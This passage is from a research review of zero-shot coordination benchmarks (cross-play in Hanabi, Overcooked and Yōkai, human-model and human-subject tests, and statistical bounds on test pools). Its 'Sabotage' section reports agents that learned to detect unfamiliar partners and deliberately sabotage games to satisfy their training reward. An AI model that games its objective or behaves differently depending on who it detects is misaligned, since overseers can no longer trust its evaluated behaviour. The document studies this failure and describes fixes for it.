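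High cross-play scores may also be limited to runs with similar settings. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, trained two groups of self-play agents, one with an α of 0.01 and the other with 0.05, in Forced Coordination, an Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. Agents tended to do well with partners from their own group, especially at the higher α, but the two groups were completely incompatible.

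### Agreement on a poor plan

The theorem guarantees that runs will agree, but they can still score poorly. As α grows without limit, the policy that all runs converge on approaches uniformly random play. Less extreme cases occur in Hanabi. With λ at 1.0, the agents in the table above scored 14.96 in both self-play and cross-play, and with α raised to 0.10 they scored 10.07 in both. Someone who looked only at the gap between the two scores would rate these agents as highly as those that scored 24.48.

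The cat and dog game can illustrate how training arrives at such a result. A right guess still earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, but in Forkel and colleagues' version, showing the animal reduces the reward by 3 instead of 5. Either the signaller or the guesser can also quit for a guaranteed reward of 1.

Showing the animal earns 10 − 3 = 7 with any sensible partner. With α between 8.1 and 8.5, the greedy agents found this plan and scored 7 in both self-play and cross-play.

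Forkel and colleagues then raised the penalty for showing the animal from 3 to 8. This reduced the plan's score to 2, but it still beat bailing out and needed no private code. Greedy agents from high-α runs nevertheless bailed out, agreeing perfectly with one another and scoring 1.

The formula for the end point shows why. With α at 8.1, a guesser who has seen the animal names it correctly about 71 percent of the time, bails out 23 percent of the time and names the wrong animal 6 percent of the time. On average this earns

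0.71 × 10 + 0.23 × 1 − 0.06 × 10 ≈ 6.7.

If showing the animal reduces the reward by 3, the signaller can expect about 3.7, which is better than the certain 1 from bailing out. If it reduces the reward by 8, the signaller can expect about −1.3, so it learns to bail out. Making the signaller greedy afterwards doesn't change which action it rates highest. A greedy guesser would never make a mistake after seeing the animal, but the signaller learned with a guesser who often did. Lowering α doesn't help, because the runs then settle on one light code or the other. No value of α leads to the compatible plan worth 2.

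The same experiment also produced hidden conventions. When showing the animal took 3 points off the score and α was between 7.5 and 7.9, signallers always showed the animal, so any two runs would score 7 together. But the guessers had also learned to read the light, and would name an animal when they saw "on" or "off" instead of bailing out. Forkel and colleagues could infer this because their cross-play matrix also included agents trained with other values of α. Among agents that always show the animal, the signallers never use the light, so the guessers' reading of it never affects the score.

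A second toy game has no signals. Two players earn 3 if both choose A or both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and nothing otherwise. High-α training makes A and B equally likely and C less likely. Players who then split their choices evenly between A and B earn 1.5 on average, with any partner, although they could earn 2 if both always chose C. Forkel and colleagues conclude that a high α keeps agents from breaking symmetries but doesn't necessarily teach agents to use those symmetries.

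Something similar happened in a full game. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns a cooperative card game into a new test of coordination with strangers. In its smaller version, nine cards of three colours lie face down. On each turn a player looks at two cards in private, moves one of them, then turns over a hint card or places one on the board. The team wins if the cards of each colour end up in one connected group. A player may end the game at the start of a turn. Each hint card still face down is then worth 5 points, so stopping early raises the score, but only if the cards are correctly grouped. Hints can show several colours at once and need not be true.

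Forkel and colleagues trained agents on the nine-card game 16 times at each value of α. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. Other settings might do better, but the result suggests that no useful coordination is possible above the threshold in this game. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested high-α training, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, all of which come close to a perfect cross-play score in Hanabi. In Yōkai, all three still showed a gap between self-play and cross-play, and the methods that did best in Hanabi did not do best.

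Ranking methods by the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores can favor a method that performs poorly. Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods in six kitchens of OvercookedV2. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a fixed set of self-play agents and earlier versions of them, had the smallest gap and the lowest self-play score in all six. In one kitchen, Demo Cook Simple, its agents averaged 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 and 36. The gap there was small mainly because the agents' self-play score was already low. Gessler and colleagues note that the set of training partners was small and that a larger one might have helped.

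### Crediting one member of a team

Testers often use cross-play to judge a single agent, but they only observe the team's score. Suppose a competent cook can deliver five soups alone, for 100 points. An agent that stands idle in a corner will score 100 with every competent partner and 0 with a copy of itself. Its cross-play score is higher than its self-play score, so a tester looking for a drop will find nothing wrong.

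In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured how much teammates rely on each other. They counted the occasions when one cook's action made a later action by the other possible, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. An occasion counted as constructive only if the object ended up in a delivered soup and the cooks were not just passing it back and forth. They applied this measure to four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP (Fictitious Co-Play), all trained with varied sets of partners to work with unfamiliar ones.

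The study used two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Only in Counter Circuit can one cook do all the work. When each agent played with a copy of itself there, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's team averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and HSP's only 1.8. The reward did not distinguish a team that worked together from one whose members mostly worked separately.

The researchers then paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. COLE ignored 89 percent of the onions and its team scored 36, while MEP ignored 76 percent and its team scored 43. HSP and FCP ignored all of them, and their teams scored 0. The scripted cook followed a fixed plan, so it could not make up for an unhelpful partner.

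People can keep a score up by changing their plans when an agent doesn't cooperate. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students to play with the four agents. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up between 70 and 98 percent of the exchanges that people started, yet the teams still averaged between 23 and 76 points. In Forced Coordination, where an ignored onion can hold up all the cooking, the agents failed to take up about 40 percent of exchanges. The correlation between reward and constructive exchanges was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. A team's reward is therefore much better evidence of cooperation when the task requires both members to contribute.

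An agent that makes few exchanges is not necessarily a bad partner. A cook who makes soups alone and keeps out of the way may be quite useful, but the measure does not count that help. It does show that a good team score in such a kitchen can come from two cooks working separately, or from one making up for the other.

Weak partners make cross-play scores understate an agent's skill, since even an excellent agent will score poorly with a partner that can barely play. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticize average scores for ignoring differences between partners. They instead compare an agent's score with each partner to the score achievable by an agent trained specifically for that partner.

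### Failures in unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues use the Button Game to show how a gap can arise without incompatible conventions. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. The second player sees the bulb and names the animal. The bulb's number reveals the animal whichever button the first player presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention.

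Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs on this game in self-play. The players succeeded with their own partners and failed with others, because each second player had learned about only the few bulbs its own partner used. A second player trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random had seen all the bulbs, and it scored perfectly with everyone. The self-play agents had never learned what an unfamiliar bulb meant, unlike users of opposite light codes, who misread a stranger's signal.

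Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the gap in Overcooked has this cause by changing the states in which training episodes began. They trained ten agents, had all of them play with each other, and saved every tenth state from these games. Each agent then continued training with itself, starting its episodes from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. No agent learned alongside an agent from another run, and total training was the same as for ordinary self-play.

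| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary | Gap, ordinary | Cross-play, saved states | Gap, saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

The remaining two kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, had almost no gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states accounts for most of the cross-play failures in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination and weaker for Coordination Ring, where more than half of the gap remained.

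One weakness of the design is that all ten agents drew their starting states from the same collection, so their training was no longer fully separate. Those states recorded where other agents tend to leave onions and plates, so the agents may have learned to fit in with those habits as well as to cope with unfamiliar scenes. The experiment shows that seeing other teams' states helps a great deal, but it does not rule out a role for conventions.

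In OvercookedV2, hidden recipes make signals useful. In a kitchen called Grounded Coordination Simple, only one cook can see the recipe and a wrong dish loses 20 points. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 with themselves and −55 in cross-play. Training from saved states raised the cross-play score only to −17. In recorded episodes, cooks placed an ingredient on the middle counter as a code, which unfamiliar partners did not understand. In Demo Cook Simple, where a cook can show the recipe by starting to prepare it, the same training raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The share of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores that comes from unfamiliar states thus varies widely, even between kitchens in the same game.

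Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play scores in some Overcooked kitchens kept improving up to an α of 0.50, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1. A higher α makes agents act more randomly in training, so they also visit more states. The improvement could come from this broader coverage, from fewer arbitrary conventions, or from both.

### Sabotage

Some agents fail in cross-play because their training rewarded them for failing. Researchers who want a varied set of test partners sometimes train agents to score well with themselves and badly with others, hoping they will discover different conventions. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that such agents can learn a simpler strategy, which is to detect when their partner is a stranger and then sabotage the game.

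Cui and colleagues started with four existing Hanabi agents as targets: Rank Bot, Color Bot, an agent from Off-Belief Learning, and Clone Bot, which imitates human play. For each target, they trained three new agents. Each new agent played three quarters of its training games with itself for the normal reward. In the rest, it played with the target, and the sign of the reward was reversed.

The new agents scored almost 24 with themselves and nearly zero with their targets, as one would expect if their conventions were completely incompatible. To find the actual cause, Cui and colleagues counted sabotages, meaning cards that an agent played even though the hints it had received proved they could not fit. Each sabotage cost the team a life, and under the study's strict scoring, a team that lost all its lives scored zero.

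They compared these agents with agents trained by their own method, ADVERSITY, in which the partner can change at every move. At each step, the partner is either the target, with the reward reversed, or the agent itself, with the normal reward. The game so far does not show which of the two will respond to the agent's next move, so the agent cannot play badly only with partners other than itself.

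| Target | Score with target, simple method | Sabotages per game, simple method | Score with target, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 0.00 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

The ADVERSITY agents also scored about 24 with themselves. Their sabotage rate was close to that of Off-Belief Learning agents, which sabotage their own partners 0.057 times per game through mistakes or risky bets. The lower count for Color Bot in the simple method is partly an artefact, because a colour hint seldom proves that a card is unplayable. Those agents played cards they knew nothing about, which is bad play but falls outside the definition of sabotage.

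Agents trained with the simple method caused 2.67 of the three life losses per game, while ADVERSITY agents caused 1.42, or roughly half. The agents trained with the simple method also sabotaged partners they had never met in training, 1.57 times per game. One of these agents scored 0.0 with its own target and 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 with the other three. The ADVERSITY agent trained against the same target scored 2.2 with it and 19.8, 10.0 and 20.6 with the others, so its failures depended on its partner's conventions.

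ADVERSITY agents averaged only 1.94 with Rank Bot because their conventions clashed, as they had learned to use colour hints to mark playable cards. Saboteurs averaged 0.00 with the same partner. Cui and colleagues could distinguish the clash of conventions from sabotage only by examining individual moves.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) attributes sabotage to a difference in what agents observe. If games with strangers look different from games with familiar partners, an agent can infer who its partner is and whether training rewards success or failure. For example, an early exchange of moves can reveal whether the partner is familiar. The paper's method tries to make the two kinds of game look alike, but it did not prevent sabotage when Lauffer and colleagues tested it in Overcooked. In Cramped Room, agents trained with the method scored 220 with themselves and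 2 in cross-play, while agents trained to be incompatible without any such safeguard scored 240 and 1.25. Both kinds stood in front of the plates so that their partner could not serve soup.

Lauffer and colleagues added a requirement that every agent's policy be the best response to at least one possible partner. Blocking the plates is not a good response to any partner, so this rules out sabotage. Agents trained to be incompatible under this rule scored 240 both with themselves and in cross-play. There are apparently few incompatible ways to play well in this kitchen, and the near-zero scores had come entirely from sabotage.

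The same rule can also reveal weaknesses that a good average hides. Lauffer and colleagues took an ordinary self-play agent that scored 240 in Cramped Room and searched for a partner that was competent with someone but did badly with this agent. They found one, and the agent scored only 4.6 with it. The self-play agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to step aside. Yet Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap in this kitchen. An agent can do very well with partners from separate runs of its own algorithm and still fail with a reasonable partner that none of those runs would produce.

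### Readings that remain open

The combination of self-play and cross-play scores narrows down the possible causes, but seldom to one.

| Self-play | Cross-play | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agents need no private convention, they share an arbitrary one, or strong partners do most of the work |
| Low | Equally low | The agents agree on a poor plan, or training failed in the same way in every run |
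| High | Low | The agents have incompatible conventions, meet unfamiliar states, sabotage strangers or have weak partners |
| Low | Higher | Strong partners carry a weak agent |

A low cross-play score can come from incompatible conventions, unfamiliar states or sabotage, and records of the games often help to identify the cause. An agent that confidently plays the wrong card after a hint has probably misread a convention. An agent that stalls beside a plate in an unusual place has more likely met an unfamiliar state, and an agent that plays cards it knows to be useless is sabotaging the game. Training from a wider range of states is a further check, since it should help more with unfamiliar states than with incompatible conventions.

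A high score is harder to investigate in this way, because the games contain no failure to examine. Records can show whether one partner did most of the work, and comparing the score with the best known one can show that the plan was poor, but neither will reveal an arbitrary convention that all the agents share.

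## Do agents that pass with their own kind also work with other algorithms and with people?

A cross-play test usually pairs agents that differ only in the random seed of their training run, so a pass does not show how they would do with less similar partners. Researchers have also paired agents with partners trained using another team's code for the same algorithm, partners trained with a different algorithm, models of human play, and people. Scores do not consistently fall as partners become less similar to the agent.

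### Another implementation

Two firms that agree on a learning algorithm will still write their own code for it. Wolski and colleagues simulated this for Other-Play, the method that randomly relabels the game during training. Having several teams build the algorithm from its description alone would be ideal but too expensive, so they built 22 variants themselves. These differed in the type of neural network, the entropy coefficient (0.01 or 0.05) and details such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and the discount on future rewards. All were trained with independent PPO on the Yōkai card game. Training each variant with eight seeds produced 176 policies.

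Half of the variants played badly even with their own training partners, with average self-play scores below 5. Wolski and colleagues dropped these 11 so that they wouldn't mistake poor play for incompatibility. Among the other 11, they compared pairs of agents from the same variant that differed only in seed with pairs from two different variants.

| Pairing | Average cross-play | 95% confidence interval |
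|---|---|---|
| Same variant, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different variants | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 is well within the margin of error. The intervals were calculated using each seed in only one pairing for each combination of variants. The usual method pairs every seed with every other one, which reuses the same agents, so a few bad runs can distort the average. In one variant, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, and at least one of those three would have appeared in 18 of the 28 possible pairings.

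Changing the code added no measurable loss beyond what changing the seed already causes, which supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, at least for Other-Play. Changing the seed still caused some loss, since every retained variant averaged at least 5 in self-play.

The study covers one game, one underlying algorithm and one coordination method. Wolski and colleagues say it remains open whether the finding holds for Off-Belief Learning, or for agents based on Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action. One team also built all the variants, chose which details to vary, and applied the same understanding of Other-Play throughout. A second team might interpret the description differently, for example by including different relabellings. Dropping the weak variants is realistic, because a developer would be unlikely to release an agent that fails in self-play, but it left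 only networks with memory. Agents trained with ordinary self-play seem more sensitive to implementation differences, since changing the entropy coefficient was enough to make Lauffer and colleagues' Overcooked agents incompatible.

### Another algorithm

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, distinguished two kinds of cross-play. Intra-algorithm cross-play, the usual test, pairs an agent with agents from other runs of its own algorithm. Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs it with agents from other algorithms. If J is the average team score, the two scores of an algorithm α are

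intra-XP(α) = the average of J(a, a′), where a and a′ come from separate runs of α

inter-XP(α) = the average of J(a, b), where a comes from α and b from any other algorithm in the pool.

The second score depends on which algorithms are in the pool. If many of them were designed to coordinate with strangers, they may raise one another's scores. Lucas and Allen therefore added a one-sided test, in which every partner comes from an algorithm not designed for that purpose.

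Their pool held 128 agents for two-player Hanabi, from nine algorithms, and each pair played 2,500 games. The partners in the one-sided test came from SAD and two older algorithms, independent Q-learning (IQL) and value decomposition networks (VDN). In IQL, each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. VDN learns the value of the team's actions as a sum of the players' values.

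| Algorithm | Self-play | Own algorithm | Other algorithms | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with both | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
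| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning agents scored highest when paired with agents trained by the same algorithm and lowest when paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Lucas and Allen suggest that they depend on all having converged on the same policy, which other algorithms would not be expected to reach. Other-Play had a milder version of this problem. Adding it to SAD with the auxiliary task improved play with the same algorithm, as in the original study, but left the score with other algorithms at 13.1.

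Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between the two kinds of cross-play was only 0.24, almost entirely because of Off-Belief Learning. Without it, the scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.95. The usual test therefore ranked the other eight algorithms much as the harder test did, though the better agents scored lower on the harder test than on the usual one. The usual test failed badly for Off-Belief Learning, the only one of the nine whose central aim is to make separate runs agree. The high correlation may not hold more widely, because eight algorithms are few and several of them are versions of SAD.

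Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, trains an agent with a partner that has many styles of play. At the start of each training game, the partner receives a random number, and the agent has to guess it from how the partner plays. Both earn extra reward when the agent guesses well. The partner therefore develops styles that are easy to tell apart but still score well, and the agent learns to work with all of them. Only this agent takes part in the tests. In a version of the cat and dog game, agents from all ten runs learned to rely on seeing the animal when there were four styles, but not when there were two, three, five or six.

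Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, offer an explanation for such differences. They recorded games between an agent and a new partner, and counted how often the agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new one in the same situation. They did this for all 900 pairings of 30 agents trained with IQL, VDN or SAD. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. How similarly the two partners play may therefore matter more than whether they were trained with the same algorithm. This would also explain why VDN and SAD agents scored better with other algorithms than with their own kind in Lucas and Allen's experiment, since two runs of one algorithm can differ more than runs of two different ones.

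An agent that starts badly with a new partner might still learn to work with it. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, let trained Hanabi agents continue learning with partners whose play stayed fixed. They measured what they call adaptation regret,

R_T = T × C* − the average of (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where T is the number of games, C_t is the score in game t and C* is the best score possible, which they set at 25. A team that scores 5 in its first game adds 20 to the regret. The measure thus counts a poor start as well as slow improvement.

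Agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained with a different algorithm or network design. IQL and Off-Belief Learning started at about the same level with the most varied set of partners. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, but Off-Belief Learning eventually overtook it. Plain IQL agents adapted as quickly as Off-Belief Learning agents in most cases, so a high score with their own kind did not make agents quicker learners. Nekoei and colleagues found that settings such as the learning rate had a large effect, but even carefully tuned agents still needed thousands of games. However, these agents only continued their ordinary training, which had not taught them to adapt quickly.

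Later agents have done better than those in these two studies. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, gave an agent a written description of the game instead of the usual string of bits, and had it choose among written actions. The descriptions of two situations that differ only in their colours are the same except for a few words, so the agent tends to treat the situations alike. Although it learned by ordinary self-play, it did as well with agents from other training runs as with itself. It also worked better with IQL agents than Off-Belief Learning agents did. The comparison used three runs per method.

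*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents from six methods with their own kind and with 40 self-play agents from four algorithms. The last three methods in the table train an agent with a varied population of partners. ScaPT, the paper's own method, saves memory by simulating the population in one network with a separate decision module for each member.

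| Method | Own algorithm | 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

The population methods did best with the self-play agents, though standard errors of about 3 points leave the order among them uncertain. Off-Belief Learning fell from first place to last, as it had with the different set of partners Lucas and Allen used. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with strangers.

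The same problem occurs outside Hanabi. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) used a game in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. They trained agents with four kinds of partners and tested them only with partners they had never met. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 280 points with new partners made the same way as their training partners, and 233 with the other three kinds. For agents trained in a population that learned together, the averages were 278 and 243. A partner can thus be new to an agent and still resemble its training partners enough to raise the score.

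Simmons and colleagues trained their agents with simulated partners that have human-like reaction delays and limited perception. The agents scored 203 with partners of this kind and 267 with unfamiliar partners of another kind. Every agent scored lowest with the slow partners, so the increase doesn't mean that these agents cooperate better. With the same unfamiliar partners, they scored about as well as agents from the two other methods.

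### Models of human play

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use a program that imitates human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four such programs for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, an online Hanabi platform.

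First, a network learned to predict which move a person had made in each situation. Imitation alone produced fragile players. When the two-player networks played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 and 18 percent of games, because small departures from human play led to situations that the data did not cover. The researchers then continued training in self-play, with the objective of minimizing

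L = (1 − λ) × L_PPO + λ × D(π_imitation, π).

L_PPO is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more points. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from the imitating one, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the two policies close. The finished two-player models averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points when paired with copies of themselves, and scored zero in at most 0.1 percent of games.

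On human games kept out of training, the models' first choice matched the person's move 63 percent of the time, which is 3 and 8 percentage points less than before the second step. The models gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

Developers who enter the challenge can train their agents on a small set of released games, including 1,858 two-player games. Each entry then plays 1,000 games with the models through an online interface, so nobody can train with the models. The two-player scores were as follows:

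| Method | Used the released human games | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitating agent | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation followed by self-play | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions in its prompt | No | 9.91 | 0 |
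| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

For comparison, the human models themselves averaged 22.76, without the limits on games that applied to the entries. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games. In three-player games it averaged 14.62, slightly ahead of the best trained agent at 14.03, but that comparison did not include an Off-Belief Learning agent. Other-Play's mean and median differ because more than half of its games went well while many others ended at or near zero.

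Off-Belief Learning, which did worst with self-play agents, did best with the models of human play. It had also done best with its own kind, so that score was a good guide to its result with the human models but not with the self-play agents. Yu and colleagues' finding about similar play suggests a reason, since Off-Belief Learning starts from the literal meaning of hints, which may bring it closer to people than to self-play agents with private codes. A second part of the challenge, which measures how well each agent predicts human moves, gives some support for this. Off-Belief Learning had an average loss of 1.33 (lower is better), the lowest of any method that used no human data, compared with 7.81 for Other-Play and 12.60 for ordinary self-play. However, human-like play alone was not enough to score well in the game, since the agent that only imitated people had a loss of 0.86 but averaged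 2.12 points.

All the games used to build these models follow the H-group conventions, a large collection of strategies that players on hanab.live learn and combine. The models therefore represent practised players from one community, and a casual player may hint quite differently. The models respond to earlier events in a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing their models with real people to future work, so a score of 21.04 shows only that an agent can work with this imitation of human play.

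### People

A team score does not measure what the human player thinks of the agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. SmartBot was the strongest rule-based player in self-play, but it was not designed to work with strangers. The participants did not know which agent they had, and the order varied. They rated the agent after each game and compared the two at the end.

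The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and to be more popular. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.71). The sample was small, and some people did far better with one agent than the other, so the result does not show that the two agents were equally good. The ratings were much clearer. People favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. The exception was mental workload.

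The 19 participants who described themselves as experienced rated the Other-Play agent lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the Other-Play agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

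The participants' comments suggest a reason. One complained about giving the agent information and said "he just throws it away". Some gave up trying to cooperate with it, which lowered their mental effort. If people stop trying to work with an agent, it may soon lose any scoring advantage, although six games per person are too few to show this. Scores improved between the first and second set of games, so people were still learning.

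In Overcooked, people's scores with an agent and their opinions of it have mostly agreed. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) compared ordinary self-play agents with agents whose training simulated a varied set of partners. In all but one kitchen, people scored higher with the second kind and preferred it. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 participants scored higher with the paper's agent than with two others. They also trusted it more than one of those two, which had trained as a best response to a population. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the new agent also did better in both performance and people's opinions.

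*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with cross-play. Its method trains an agent in many kitchens with many partners. The agent had the highest average score in cross-play with its own kind, with models that imitate people, and with 73 human participants, who also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. It had never trained in the standard kitchens used for the tests, while most of the other agents had trained in each of them.

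These results suggest that cross-play can help identify good partners for people in Overcooked. Results may differ between the two games because Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, whereas Hanabi players have to infer what a partner meant by a hint. In all four Overcooked studies, the researchers also tested a method they had proposed themselves. Simmons and colleagues observe that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people, and plan to do so with 100 participants, who will each play with all four of the team's types of agent.

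### The assumption of an agreed algorithm

Defenders of the usual test can object that it was never meant to cover all these partners. Strict zero-shot coordination assumes that partners have agreed on a learning algorithm and, as Muglich and colleagues point out, that they have no data on how particular partners behave. By that standard, a low score with partners who never agreed on the algorithm is not a failure of Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning. Wolski and colleagues adopt the strict definition for this reason and do not consider play between different algorithms.

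This position has a good argument behind it. Suppose that half of all strangers in the cat and dog game switch the light on for the cat and the other half for the dog. A guesser who sees the light on and knows nothing else about its partner will be right half the time whatever it says, so its guesses average 0 points. No training method can improve on that at a first encounter. Nekoei and colleagues similarly think it may be unreasonable to expect one algorithm to play Hanabi well with any expert partner, and they conclude that agents should learn to adapt quickly.

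The argument defends the algorithm, but if the test assumes an agreed algorithm, a good score is evidence only about partners that use it. An agent sold to the public will also meet partners that don't. People, in particular, cannot adopt Other-Play before a game. Siu and colleagues note that human Hanabi players usually settle their conventions beforehand and review their games afterwards, which is closer to learning over a few games than to meeting as strangers. Hu and colleagues also presented cross-play as a convenient proxy for coordination with people, so its results should be checked against tests with people as well.

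Firms that make self-driving cars could more plausibly agree on one algorithm, because a regulator could require it. The strict test would then be the right one for encounters between those cars, and Wolski and colleagues' result suggests that differences in the firms' code need not do much harm. But passing that test would not show that the cars also work with the human drivers and pedestrians on the same roads.

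## How many independent partners does a test pool contain?

If an agent works well with all 20 partners in a test pool, confidence that it will work well with the next partner should depend on how many of the 20 behave differently from one another. Partners from the same algorithm, code base or vendor may behave so alike that an agent that passes with one will almost certainly pass with the rest.

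### The bound from a perfect pass

Let p be the agent's failure rate, meaning the share of the partners it will meet in use with which it would fail. If a tester draws n partners at random from that population, the chance that the agent works with all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect pass, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a pass less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains, the 95 percent upper bound:

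p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent partners, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Passing with 20 independent partners does not rule out frequent failures. An agent that fails with one unfamiliar partner in ten still has a 12 percent chance of passing with all 20.

Now suppose the 20 partners come from two families of ten, and the members of each family behave alike. Once the agent has passed with one member of a family, testing it with the other nine adds no information. The tester has therefore made only two independent draws, and the bound rises from 14 to 78 percent.

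If the tester drew each of the 20 partners independently from all the partners the agent will meet, the 14 percent bound would hold even if that population contained families of similar partners. But testers seldom do this. They choose a few algorithms or models and generate many partners from each, so they sample only the families from the wider population.

Members of a family usually resemble one another without being identical. If r is the correlation between the results of any two partners, a standard approximation for the number of independent partners is

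n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With r at 0.1, 20 partners count as about 7 independent ones, and with r at 0.5 they count as about 2. As the pool grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand partners count as fewer than two. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the bound that a perfect pass gives.

The bound also assumes that each partner plays enough games to give a clear result, and that the developer has not used the pool to choose or tune the agent. Most importantly, it assumes that the partners come from the population the agent will meet in use, in the same proportions. Passing with 299 independently drawn Other-Play agents would put the failure rate with Other-Play agents below 1 percent, but it would not limit the failure rate with a partner like Color Bot, the colour-hinting Hanabi agent with which Other-Play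 agents do badly.

Counting families can also be too pessimistic. If a regulator allowed only two driving algorithms on the road and a car had passed with both, no untested families would remain. The bound applies when the pool is a sample from a larger population.

### Programs written apart

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million.

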